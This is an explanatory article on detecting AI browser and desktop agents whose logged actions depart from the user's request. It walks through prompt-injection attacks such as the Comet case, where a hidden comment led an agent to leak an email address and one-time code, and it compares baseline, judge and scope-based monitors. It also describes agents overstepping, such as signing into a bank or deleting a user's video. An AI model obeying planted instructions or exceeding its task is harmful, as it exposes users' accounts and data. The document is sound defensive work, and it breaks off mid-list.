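# Detecting when an AI agent's actions do not match its task

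## What an agent's log shows, and when it departs from the task

Task-mismatch detection means comparing what an AI agent did with what its user asked for, and flagging the actions that no legitimate way of doing the task would explain. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening pages, clicking, filling in forms or calling other software tools. A browser agent does this inside a web browser, often the user's own, where the user has already signed in to email, shops and a bank, so the agent can reach most of what the user can. Software that runs agents can keep an action log, which records the request, the actions, their targets and sometimes the results. This log is the main evidence for working out later whether the agent departed from the task.

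Checking an agent's log for departures from its task is an idea that comes from intrusion detection. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Incidents are violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. An organisation writes such policies in advance and they stay the same from day to day, but the standard for an agent's actions changes with each request. Opening a bank account page is right when the user wants to know a balance, but very hard to explain when the user wanted a summary of the news.

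### A summary request and six lines of log

Suppose that a user has a news article open and asks a browser agent to summarise it. The log of what follows, invented here for illustration, looks like this:

| Line | Time | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | user request | (none) | "Summarise this article" |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | read page | news.example, article on a tram line | text returned, 1,840 words |
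| 3 | 09:14:09 | open page | bank.example, login page | page loaded |
| 4 | 09:14:12 | click | bank.example, "Sign in" button | signed in with saved password |
| 5 | 09:14:15 | read page | bank.example, account page | balance and last ten payments |
| 6 | 09:14:21 | reply to user | (none) | summary, 120 words |

Line 1 gives the stated task in the user's own words. Each later line is a step, which consists of one action by the agent and the result it received. The steps on one task make up a session. The time column shows the order and pace of the steps (this session takes 19 seconds). The action column names the tool the agent used, the target column gives the page or button the tool acted on, and the result column shows what came back. The result in line 5 is much more private than anything the agent needs to summarize a tram story.

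Real logs have similar fields. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring data. Its *Gen AI* lists standard names for the fields that hold a conversation identifier (which links the lines of one session), a tool's name, arguments and result, and the messages sent to the model, including the user's request. According to the same list, arguments, results and messages may contain sensitive information, and software is allowed to filter or truncate the messages. Some real logs will therefore lack the request in line 1 or have only part of it.

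Lines 2 and 6 record the work the user asked for. Nothing in the request explains lines 3 to 5, and the user, who sees only a decent summary, has no reason to suspect they happened. But visiting the bank's site is not enough to show a mismatch. If the article had been a notice about new fees that the bank publishes only to signed-in customers, the agent would have had to log in to read it, and the same visits would have been correct.

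### How a request for a summary reached a one-time code

Indirect prompt injection is one well-documented way that an agent asked for a summary can end up in a private account. Somebody plants instructions in a page, an email or a file, and the agent reads them while working and follows them as if the user had given them. In August 2025, the company behind the Brave browser published a case in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explained that Comet passed part of the web page to its language model without separating the user's instructions from the page's untrusted content, so the model could treat a stranger's text as a command.

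Their demonstration began with an ordinary click on a button for summarising the current page. A log of the session would have shown roughly the following:

1. The agent reads a Reddit post. One of the comments under it contains instructions, hidden behind a spoiler tag that covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The agent opens the user's account-details page at Perplexity and extracts the user's email address.
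3. It opens a variant address for the same service, which the browser counts as a different domain, so that the existing login does not apply. There it starts a fresh login with the email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
4. It opens Gmail, where the user has already signed in, and reads the code.
5. It replies to the original Reddit comment with both the email address and the code.

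Whoever planted the comment could then take over the user's Perplexity account. After the first click the user did nothing further.

Most of these entries look ordinary on their own, since people do ask agents to check an account setting, log in somewhere, look for a message or post a reply. The problem shows only when the entries are compared with the request, because summarizing a Reddit thread requires none of them. An agent's commentary on its own work may not help much either. Willison (2025), a software developer's weblog, quotes the line "Opening Gmail to check recent email" from the trace on screen in a later Brave demonstration. On its own, that line could describe an ordinary errand.

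The browser's usual defences did not help, because the browser treated the agent's visit to Gmail as a visit by the account's owner. Browsers separate websites by origin (the combination of scheme, host name and port), and the same-origin policy stops a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this separation is useless against an agent that follows planted instructions, because the agent moves between sites with the user's full privileges.

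Accounts differ on whether Perplexity fully fixed the flaw. Brave reported it on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity put a first fix in place two days later, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. A final test on 13 August suggested that a patch was working. Chaikin and Sahib published on 20 August and later added a note that the kind of attack they had described was still not fully mitigated. Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

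The dispute over one patch matters less in light of other attacks. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to attack Comet and a way to attack a second browser, Fellou, where merely asking the agent to go to a page sent that page's text to the model. They called the problem systemic for AI browsers. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launch. It reports that a request to summarise a hostile page could end with the user's Gmail contents on an attacker's server. Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported an attack on Comet that started from a calendar invitation and ended with files leaving the user's machine. In one version, the browser issued a warning only after the data had gone. Zenity confirmed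 a fix for that attack in February 2026. Vendors can fix each of these flaws as it is found, but new attacks have so far kept producing the same pattern in the log, a modest request followed by visits to private accounts.

### When an action is off-task

"Nothing in the request accounts for it" is a loose test, and a detector needs a tighter one. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, supplied a definition which they also used to label the steps of a benchmark. They consider an action together with the user's instruction, the history of the session and what is on the screen at that moment. The action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

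- The agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, and not in response to some other directive, such as text planted in a page.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- A person could reasonably interpret it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the task.

An action that fails any of the three is a mismatch, meaning it cannot be justified as part of a legitimate way of doing what the user asked.

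Under this definition, an action is aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, even if it is inefficient, exploratory or fails completely. Ning and colleagues told the people labelling actions not to count setup, navigation, recovery from an earlier error or tidying up, such as closing a tab, as misaligned. If an action could plausibly support the task, labellers were to prefer "aligned". An agent that opens three other reports on the tram line to check a councillor's name is therefore still on task, even though it has wasted some time.

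Each kind of mismatch occurs when one of these conditions fails. If the first fails, the agent has obeyed planted instructions, as Comet did. This is a mismatch even if it causes no harm. For example, an agent that clicks an unrelated advertisement because of a pop-up has stopped working for the user.

If the second condition fails with no attacker involved, the result is unintended harm, in which the agent's own bad reasoning exposes private information, corrupts data or destroys something. Ning and colleagues constructed an example in which the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video and saved as a separate file. The agent does this and checks the new file, but then deletes the original video, apparently to clean up.

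The third condition covers irrelevant activity, such as opening an unrelated application or website. This does no direct harm, but it wastes time and makes the agent less reliable.

The bank visit in the running example could be any of these. If the tram article contained a hidden instruction to open the bank's site, the agent obeyed planted instructions. If the article was clean and the agent signed in by mistake, it caused unintended harm by loading the user's payments into a session that didn't need them. If it had only opened the login page, the visit would have been merely irrelevant. To tell an attack from a mistake, an investigator needs the text that the agent read in line 2, but this log contains only the text's length.

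Ning and colleagues framed their task as judging an action before it runs, when its consequences can only be guessed. Someone reading the log afterwards has more evidence to judge by, because they can see what the bank page returned, but by then the agent has already read it.

### Why unusual and off-task are different properties

Before agents arrived, computer security already had two broad ways of finding trouble in logs, anomaly detection and misuse detection. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes anomaly detection in network security as monitoring activity for deviations from profiles of normality that the system learned earlier. Misuse detection uses a list of known bad patterns and treats everything that matches none of them as normal. A misuse detector with a rule for the Comet sequence (a summary request, then an email inbox, then a public reply) would catch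 a repeat of that attack but miss the bank visit, because nobody had written a rule for it. An anomaly detector might catch the bank visit without a rule, but it would also flag harmless actions that happen to be new.

Neither method directly measures whether an action is off-task. Both measure how unusual an action is compared with past actions, so they can miss actions that do not fit the request and flag ones that do. If a user has the agent pay bills every Friday, lines 3 to 5 look ordinary to a detector that compares sites with past sites, because the user's history includes regular visits to the bank. Those actions are still wrong when the request was for a summary. If a user asks the agent to fetch a form from the tax office for the first time, the same detector may flag the visit even though it is legitimate. Building the request into the profile, for example by learning where agents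 normally go after a request for a summary, can narrow the gap. That detector still measures rarity, so it can flag a good but uncommon way of doing the task.

Lecture slides from UC Riverside on Sommer and Paxson's paper list a "semantic gap" among the basic difficulties of looking for outliers, meaning the gap between a detector's results and what they mean for the people running the system. A detector can flag this user's agent for opening a bank page at nine in the morning because it has hardly ever done so before, but somebody must still work out whether that matters. They can't safely decide by looking only for malice. NIST notes that many incidents are not malicious, such as when a user enters the wrong address and accidentally tries to connect to a system without authorisation. An agent that departs from its task by itself, without an attacker's involvement, is a similar case.

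### Counting a detector's mistakes

A flag is a detector's report that a step or a session looks like a mismatch. Some flags will be wrong and some mismatches will pass without one, and four measures describe how often. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 50 contain a real mismatch. The counts are invented:

| | Real mismatch | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
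| Not flagged | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are real mismatches, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of real mismatches that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are real mismatches, here 40 of 59, or about 68 percent.

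People easily confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate sessions that get flagged, with the share of flags that are false. The 19 legitimate sessions flagged here are only 2 percent of all legitimate sessions, which sounds negligible, but they are 32 percent of all flags, which the person checking the flags will notice. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also falls as real mismatches become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

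No single measure is enough, since a detector that flags every session has perfect recall, and one that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. Recall also depends on whether one counts steps or sessions. Three of the five steps in the invented log are mismatches, so a detector that flags only line 5 finds one mismatched step in three but has full recall for this session when sessions are counted. Counting sessions probably suits a security team that opens the whole log after any flag. A tool that is supposed to stop the agent before it signs in has to flag a step before line 5.

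Detectors for agents take one of three approaches, or combine them. Some learn a baseline, a statistical profile of past behaviour, and flag what departs from it. Others pass each action, along with the request, to a judge, a separate model that decides whether the action serves the stated task. A third group defines a scope (the sites, data and actions permitted for the task) before the agent starts, and counts anything outside it as a violation. Chaikin and Sahib recommended checking actions independently against the user's request and keeping permissions to a minimum. The approaches differ in how much they need from the log. A baseline can work with little more than site names and times, while a judge needs the request and often the text of the pages as well. They also differ in whether a request as short as "Summarise this article" is enough to determine which sites are legitimate, and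 in how many false alarms they raise when nearly every session is innocent.

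## The first approach: learn normal behaviour and flag departures

A company that runs an agent to process invoices can expect it to open the accounting system, the list of suppliers and the inbox where bills arrive. If it opens personnel records, something is probably wrong, and a security team can recognise this even if it has never seen the attack or mistake behind it. Software can flag such departures by comparing the agent's actions with a baseline, which is a description of its normal behaviour.

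The best argument for the method is that it needs no list of known attacks. An agent that obeys a planted instruction usually does something the user's request would rarely lead to. Comparing its actions with a profile of past sessions can reveal this whether the instruction came in a comment, a screenshot or a calendar invitation, as in the attacks on Comet.

The method can also work from site names and times alone, which makes it practical for a team to check every session. It suits an agent with one narrow job especially well, because such an agent does much the same thing every day and departures stand out.

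### From user accounts to app descriptions

The idea goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), in which Dorothy Denning hypothesised that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so a break-in should show up as an abnormal pattern in the audit records. Her model keeps a profile of how each subject, usually a user, normally uses each object, such as a file or a program, and compares new records with that profile.

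Security companies later sold the same idea as user behaviour analytics. According to *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar column by a security executive at Exabeam, such products profile each employee's behaviour, including the systems they open, their login patterns, their data use and their administrative actions. Exabeam makes these products and now also sells baselines for agents. The approach works because people have regular habits. If somebody who keeps office hours signs in at three in the morning, an analyst may want to investigate, even though the password was correct.

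Neither Denning's model nor the commercial products take into account what a person was trying to do. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014), a study of phone apps by Alessandra Gorla and colleagues, came closer. It presented CHABADA, a tool that grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics of their store descriptions, then looked for apps that used sensitive phone functions in ways that were unusual for their group. For example, sending text messages is unusual for a weather app but normal for a messaging app. Without using known malware patterns, CHABADA flagged 56 percent of previously unseen malicious apps. An app's description states its purpose, much as a user's request to an agent does, so the same method can be applied to agents by comparing each session with others that had the same kind of task.

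### How surprising is a visit to the bank?

In the example of the summary request that ended at a bank's account page, the company might have logs of 12,000 earlier sessions with its browser agent, 10,000 of them summaries and 2,000 bill payments (all figures in this example are invented). The agent visited a banking site in 20 of the summary sessions, so the conditional probability of a banking site, given a summary task, is 20/10,000, or 0.002.

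Detectors often convert such a probability into a measure of surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂ P(site type | task type)

Each additional bit of surprise halves the probability. For the summary session, −log₂(0.002) is about 9 bits, roughly as surprising as tossing nine heads in a row. Among the bill-paying sessions, 80 percent visited a banking site, and −log₂(0.8) is about 0.3 bits. If the operator sets the threshold at 8 bits, the detector flags the bank visit after a summary request but not after a request to pay a bill.

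This looks like the right answer, but it depends on how somebody has sorted the tasks. The same logs give very different results under other groupings:

| Past sessions in the group | Sessions | Touched a banking site | Share | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 12,000 | 1,620 | 13.5% | 2.9 bits |
| Bill payments | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 0.3 bits |
| Summaries | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 9.0 bits |
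| Summaries of articles about bank charges | 25 | 18 | 72% | 0.5 bits |
| All other summaries | 9,975 | 2 | 0.02% | 12.3 bits |

If the operator pools all tasks, the bank visit's score drops to 2.9 bits and the visit is not flagged, because the bill payments make banking sites look ordinary. If the operator instead splits the summaries further, 18 of the 20 unusual cases prove legitimate. In those cases, the article was about bank charges, and the agent followed a link to check a bank's published fees. A detector that treats all summaries as one group would have flagged all 20 sessions, and at least 18 of those flags would have been false.

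Finer groups therefore help, but each one contains fewer sessions. The 72 percent figure is based on only 25, so a few more could change it a lot. Somebody also had to think of a separate group for articles about bank charges, which is easy in hindsight, but nobody would have got the idea from the site names and times.

Sites need grouping too. Suppose the agent opens a town council's website to check a date in the tram story, and no earlier session has visited that site. A count of zero would make the surprise infinite, so statisticians commonly add one to the count, which here gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 and a surprise of 13.3 bits. The council's website then looks more suspicious than the bank login. Grouping sites into categories such as government, news and banking fixes this. Without it, an operator will get a flag for nearly every unfamiliar link, because the web has so many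 rarely visited sites. But grouping also hides a visit to a fraudulent bank among visits to real ones.

### Learning the order and content of tool calls

Counting site types ignores most of what a log contains. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, built a profile from the order and content of an agent's tool calls. Their system, TraceAegis, learns only from normal sessions. One of their two test agents works for a clinic. A patient describes some symptoms, and the agent fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments fit, and collects a checklist for a visit to each. TraceAegis learns what is normal for this agent as follows:

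1. **Record the calls.** A gateway between the agent and its tools stores the input and output of each call and the order of the calls. Liu and colleagues chose this record because operators often cannot see an agent's prompts or internal reasoning.
2. **Give each tool a level.** The program starts from the earliest position at which a tool appears in any session and adjusts the levels until all the sessions fit one hierarchy. The keyword tool comes first and the recommendation tool second. The departments share a third level, because the agent may call orthopaedics before psychiatry in one session and after it in another.
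3. **Cut sessions into units.** A session that visits two departments becomes two short sequences, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, each with the keyword and recommendation calls in front.
4. **Write rules.** A language model reads each unit and extracts what led to the action, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics. It then merges the rules of units with the same sequence of tools, so that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
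5. **Check new sessions.** TraceAegis flags a session if one of its units has a sequence that never occurred before. If the sequence is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rule, and flags, for example, a patient with foot pain whom the agent has sent to ear, nose and throat.

Comparing conditions comes closer to detecting a mismatch than counting sites does. The log records the patient's symptoms as tool inputs, so the profile contains part of the request even though TraceAegis never reads the prompt.

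Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a second agent that files purchase requests for a car maker. For each, they generated 1,300 benign sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had tool sequences that never occur in normal work, such as a search of the disk for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as back pain referred to psychiatry. The results depend heavily on which language model writes and checks the rules. Liu and colleagues give no count of false alarms, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures fit a test on 300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions per agent, and the last column follows from that by arithmetic:

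| Agent | Language model | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarms among 300 benign sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 10 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.927 | 0.970 | 23 |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 0.722 | 0.933 | 108 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 21 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.940 | 0.933 | 18 |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 0.767 | 0.713 | 65 |

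With the two better models, TraceAegis flags 3 to 8 percent of benign sessions, but with Gemma it flags more than a third of those at the clinic.

The learned history seems to help. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to find the anomalies without it, recall was 0.777 for the clinic and 0.757 for purchasing, at similar precision. The hierarchy matters most. Without it, the clinic's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, high only if both are) fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. The rules also became muddled, and one mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

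Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The company's testers planted attacks. In one, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings at runtime. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such attacks. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm count for this test, although it was the closest to real use.

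All three agents follow a designed workflow, which is the easiest setting for a baseline. An agent that browses the open web has no equivalent of the clinic's three levels. TraceAegis also needs a clean history. By design, new sessions can add relations between tools but can never remove learned ones. If the training logs contained an attack, the program would treat its sequence as normal from then on.

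### Learning from labelled attacks

Two later detectors train on sessions labelled by whether something went wrong, so they learn what departures look like as well as what normal behaviour looks like. This gives up part of the main advantage of a baseline, since they may be less able to detect an attack unlike those in the training data, but they do not have to treat everything new as suspicious.

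ProjGuard, which Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *ProjGuard*, designed for agents that operate a whole desktop computer, reads only the text that the agent writes as it works. At each step, the program takes everything the agent has written so far in the session and turns the words into a list of 2,048 numbers, a crude fingerprint of its vocabulary. It then projects the list onto a single line. A standard method, linear discriminant analysis, chooses the line so that the averages of the safe and unsafe training sessions lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. If z is the session's current position on that line, and c_safe and c_unsafe are the two averages, then

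risk = σ(|z − c_safe| − |z − c_unsafe|)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A session halfway between the averages scores 0.5, and one that drifts towards the unsafe average scores higher. Above 0.6, ProjGuard raises an alert and calls in a second, stronger model, which looks at the screen and proposes the next action.

Contreras and colleagues rewrote 50 prompt-injection tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark for desktop agents, into 980 variants. They fitted the line on 196 sessions and tested it on the other 784. Without protection, an agent running on GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in 16 percent of sessions and completed 59 percent of its tasks. With ProjGuard, it behaved unsafely in 3 percent of sessions and completed 65 percent of its tasks. Calling the stronger model at every step did slightly better, with 2 percent unsafe and 66 percent completed, but took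 708 model calls per task, compared with 6 for ProjGuard. On 50 tasks from another benchmark, RiosWorld, ProjGuard reached 4 percent unsafe and 64 percent completed without refitting.

These figures measure the alarm and the rescue together, and the rescue accounts for much of the gain. When Contreras and colleagues kept the alarm but used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, for the rescue, 12 percent of sessions were still unsafe. They report no false-positive rate and acknowledge that they still need to measure it. A needless alert does little harm in their set-up, because the second model can carry on with the task, but it would be a bigger problem if a person had to read every alert.

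The line was also fitted to few unsafe sessions, only 14 of 196. The test sessions are variants of the same 50 tasks, so the line may partly depend on phrases that recur across variants. And an agent's words don't always reveal unsafe behaviour, as in Brave's Gmail demonstration, where the agent's commentary sounded harmless.

A detector can fail to help if its definition of abnormal behaviour is unsuitable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a detector to find reasoning errors, redundant steps and failures to stop. Ning and colleagues would count many of these as aligned, since the agent is still trying to do its task. When Contreras and colleagues adapted TrajAD to their own tests, 20 percent of sessions were unsafe, compared with 16 percent without protection, and completion fell from 59 to 54 percent. The difference in safety is small enough to be noise. Contreras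 and colleagues suspect that interventions came at the wrong moments but have not confirmed it.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives an investigator more to work with because it labels each step. It starts from the observation that in a successful injection, the agent works normally, reads something poisoned, and then starts to serve somebody else. In one example, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan. The result contains a supposed policy that every application needs sensitive information sent to an outside address for review. In the next step, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary.

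DriftNet reads a session in three stages:

1. A ready-made language encoder turns each step (the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the inputs and the result) into 768 numbers. The program adds four more by checking the email and web addresses in the agent's action against the user's known contacts and organisation.
2. A small neural network with fewer than two million parameters reads all the steps together, so that a later action can change how it interprets an earlier one.
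3. The network produces a verdict on the whole session and one of four labels for every step: benign, injection point, hijacked, or failed injection, which means that the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it.

If the tram article in the running example contained a hidden instruction, the ideal output would mark line 2 as the injection point, lines 3 to 5 as hijacked and line 6 as benign. An investigator would then know which page to distrust and which actions to undo.

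Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on AgentDrift, their own collection of 12,536 sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They tested it once, on 1,722 sessions whose task templates did not occur in training. Of these, 775 were compromised, and DriftNet flagged 763. It raised 14 false alarms among the 947 uncompromised sessions, a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent, and its F1 score was 0.983. It found the exact point of entry in 98.7 percent of the compromised sessions. It caught 98.6 percent of attacks in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then returned to its task, while a simple comparison model that counted outside addresses and suspicious keywords caught 11 percent. DriftNet raised no alarm on any of the 218 sessions in which the agent saw an injection and resisted it.

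Six of the 14 false alarms came from web tasks, where 3.9 percent of the uncompromised sessions set off an alarm, against 0.5 percent in email and banking and none in medicine. Pinjari and Saint-Germain explain that legitimate browsing also reaches unfamiliar addresses, so an agent that opens an outside site and collects its links can look like one that is sending data away. Another six came from coding, where routine clean-up can resemble the aftermath of a break-in. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because DriftNet gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 0.99. It tended to miss attacks that stayed inside the user's own accounts, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder.

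The headline score probably overstates how well DriftNet detects attacks. A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote every session in AgentDrift, including the attacks, so a detector may learn patterns specific to that model along with the signs of an attack. In particular, each session takes place in an invented world of names and companies, and the worlds correlate with the labels. Looking up which world a session belongs to gives the right verdict 86.9 percent of the time, and DriftNet's encoder receives the names as input. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report this themselves and argue, reasonably, that it cannot explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a session. The sessions are also only 3 to 11 steps long, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold on real traffic or against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

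### A cheap first pass over every session

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection uses statistics to select sessions for closer review. It covers agents that companies build with Google's development kit and run on its cloud platform. It was in private preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* directs customers to a request form. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it runs alongside an older Google product that looks for known signs of malice, such as connections to bad addresses.

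The system first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions in full and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. If a case needs more analysis, the system examines individual tool calls, their parameters and their history within the conversation.

Google's example is an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down each time, until it has fetched the whole catalogue. Every call succeeds and none breaks an explicit rule. The statistical scan flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The language model classifies the activity as systematic scraping and reports resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95 percent.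 It recommends limiting how fast this user can call the tool, or blocking it.

The flag is sensible, but the session is not clearly a task mismatch. The agent did what the user asked, and the problem is the user, or a tool that returns the whole catalogue to anyone who keeps asking. In the summary example, the more important error is missing a mismatch. The agent that signed in to the bank took three extra steps in a 19-second session, which is not unusual in volume or repetition. Unless the scan also checks where the agent went and what the user had asked for, it would let the session through, and the language model would never read it. The scan therefore limits how many mismatches the later layers can find.

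Agent Anomaly Detection also needs logs of the prompts and responses, not just metadata, because the language model has to read the exchange. It runs outside the live request path, so it does not slow the agent down, but an application can use a finding only to block later calls or halt a later turn. Google Cloud's overview gives no false-alarm rate. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, an engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the company is working on letting customers define what counts as an anomaly in their business and test the definition on past traffic.

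### Agents without a stable normal

Critics can object that a general-purpose agent has no normal behaviour to learn. It might summarise an article, book a train and compare insurance policies for the same user within an hour. The TechRadar column concedes much of this, although its author works for a company that sells baselines. Agents may legitimately run around the clock, contact dozens of services within seconds and choose their own route to a goal, so they lack the regularities that make people predictable.

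Many companies find this difficult. In November 2026, Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reported that 43.6 percent of them had trouble defining normal behaviour for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said that their organisation was not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines of that behaviour, while about two in five called it very or extremely effective. About three quarters kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only around half did so for agents. The obstacles to wider use that respondents named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. Just over half said that they typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an unusual event of any kind, so false positives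 can take up a lot of staff time.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural detection, so it benefits from a finding that companies struggle with such detection and plan to spend more on it (43 percent named agents as their main investment in this area). The answers are also self-assessments. In the same survey, 87 percent said their baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation, which is hard to reconcile with the other answers unless respondents were thinking mainly of people. Still, the findings on false alarms seem more credible than the spending plans, because a seller of baselines has little reason to exaggerate how often baselines raise false alarms.

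The usual reply is to narrow the baseline. The TechRadar column recommends comparing each agent with its own history, so that a finance agent's use of the accounting system counts as normal but its use of the personnel software does not. This answers the objection for agents with one job, such as the invoice agent or the clinic's agent. An operator could even write down the agent's role in advance instead of having the detector learn it, which belongs to the third approach.

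A single browser agent that does everything for its user has no such role, so the operator has to use a baseline for each type of task, as CHABADA did for apps. Grouping is again a problem, because to put "Summarise this article" with the other summaries, the detector needs the request, which the most basic logs do not contain, and a way to interpret it, probably another language model. Common tasks would soon build up enough history, but a request that hardly anyone has made before, such as contesting a parking fine in a foreign city, has no similar sessions to compare with. The detector must then either flag nearly every step or use a broader group, in which a visit to the bank's website looks ordinary.

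## The second approach: ask a model whether each action serves the request

The second approach uses a language model as a judge, which reads each action together with the request and decides whether the action serves it. A person could make this judgment without seeing any earlier sessions. If an agent were contesting a parking fine in a foreign city, a person reading its log would expect it to open the city's website and perhaps a translation service, but would wonder why it had opened the user's medical records.

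Whether an action is a mismatch depends on the request, so a detector has to read both. A model acting as a judge can do this. In the summary example, a baseline needed a separate group for articles about bank charges before it could accept a visit to a bank's website. A judge can read the article, find that it is about bank charges and accept the visit the first time it happens. It can also give a reason for its verdict that an analyst can check, for example that the article is about a tram line and nothing in it calls for a bank login.

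This approach requires extra language model calls, often one or more for every action. The model can also misjudge what a task involves, which can make its verdicts wrong.

### Three ways to put the question

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, broke both the request and the agent's behaviour into small instructions and compared them. Their program, Task Shield, works as follows:

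1. A language model lists every instruction in the user's message, including implied ones. For the tram article, the list has one entry, "summarise this article".
2. As the agent works, the model extracts instructions in the same way from the agent's plans and tool calls, and from whatever the tools return.
3. The model scores each new instruction from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's instructions, and Task Shield adds up the scores. Intermediate steps and reasonable attempts count as contributions.
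4. If the total is 0, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks the tool call, if there is one, and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of what the user asked for.

Signing in to a bank does not help summarize a tram story, so it should score 0. If the article contained a planted instruction, Task Shield might flag that instruction earlier, when the tool returned the page's text.

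Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle travel, office work, banking and Slack messages while attackers plant instructions in the data. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the judge. The most effective of three attacks succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases without protection and in 2.1 percent with Task Shield. Under that attack, Task Shield also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 50.1 to 69.8 percent.

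The threshold of 0 is lenient, and the score measures only whether an action is useful. Suppose the user asks for the summary by email and the agent attaches the bank's account page. Sending the email still contributes to the task, so it would probably score above 0, even though it fails Ning and colleagues' condition about undesired consequences.

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes a program called InferAct. It first shows a model only the agent's actions and their results, and asks what task the agent appears to be doing. It then compares the answer with the real request. From lines 3 to 5 of the invented log, a model would probably infer "check the balance and recent payments", which is clearly different from the requested summary.

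The inferred task can be more specific than the request, but not less specific. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench does not fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. If the inferred task does not fulfil the request but the agent may still be halfway through, a model is given another prompt to judge whether the agent is making progress.

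InferAct runs only when the agent attempts an action listed in advance as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". If it finds a mismatch, it alerts the user, who makes the final decision. In one shopping task, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent had selected custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the mismatch, but the comparison methods did not. Fang and colleagues tested three kinds of task with three models as judges, and InferAct had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for mismatches and for legitimate behaviour) in eight of the nine combinations. Some of those winning scores were still low. With GPT-4 Turbo on the shopping tasks, InferAct scored 0.570, compared with 0.400 for asking the model whether the session was correct.

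Checking only critical actions saves time and leaves the agent free to explore, but it would miss the bank visit unless the list of critical actions included signing in to a bank. Fang and colleagues also assume that the user's request is unambiguous.

Ning and colleagues built DeAction for agents that operate a whole computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It checks every action before it runs and does not need the agent's own reasoning. Most actions are routine, so DeAction begins with a quick check, in which a model decides whether the action is clearly a normal step in the task, such as opening an email program when the task is to send an email. The model may give only a one-sentence reason. If it has any doubt, the action goes on to a slower analysis in four parts:

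1. Injection analysis looks for planted instructions on the current screen.
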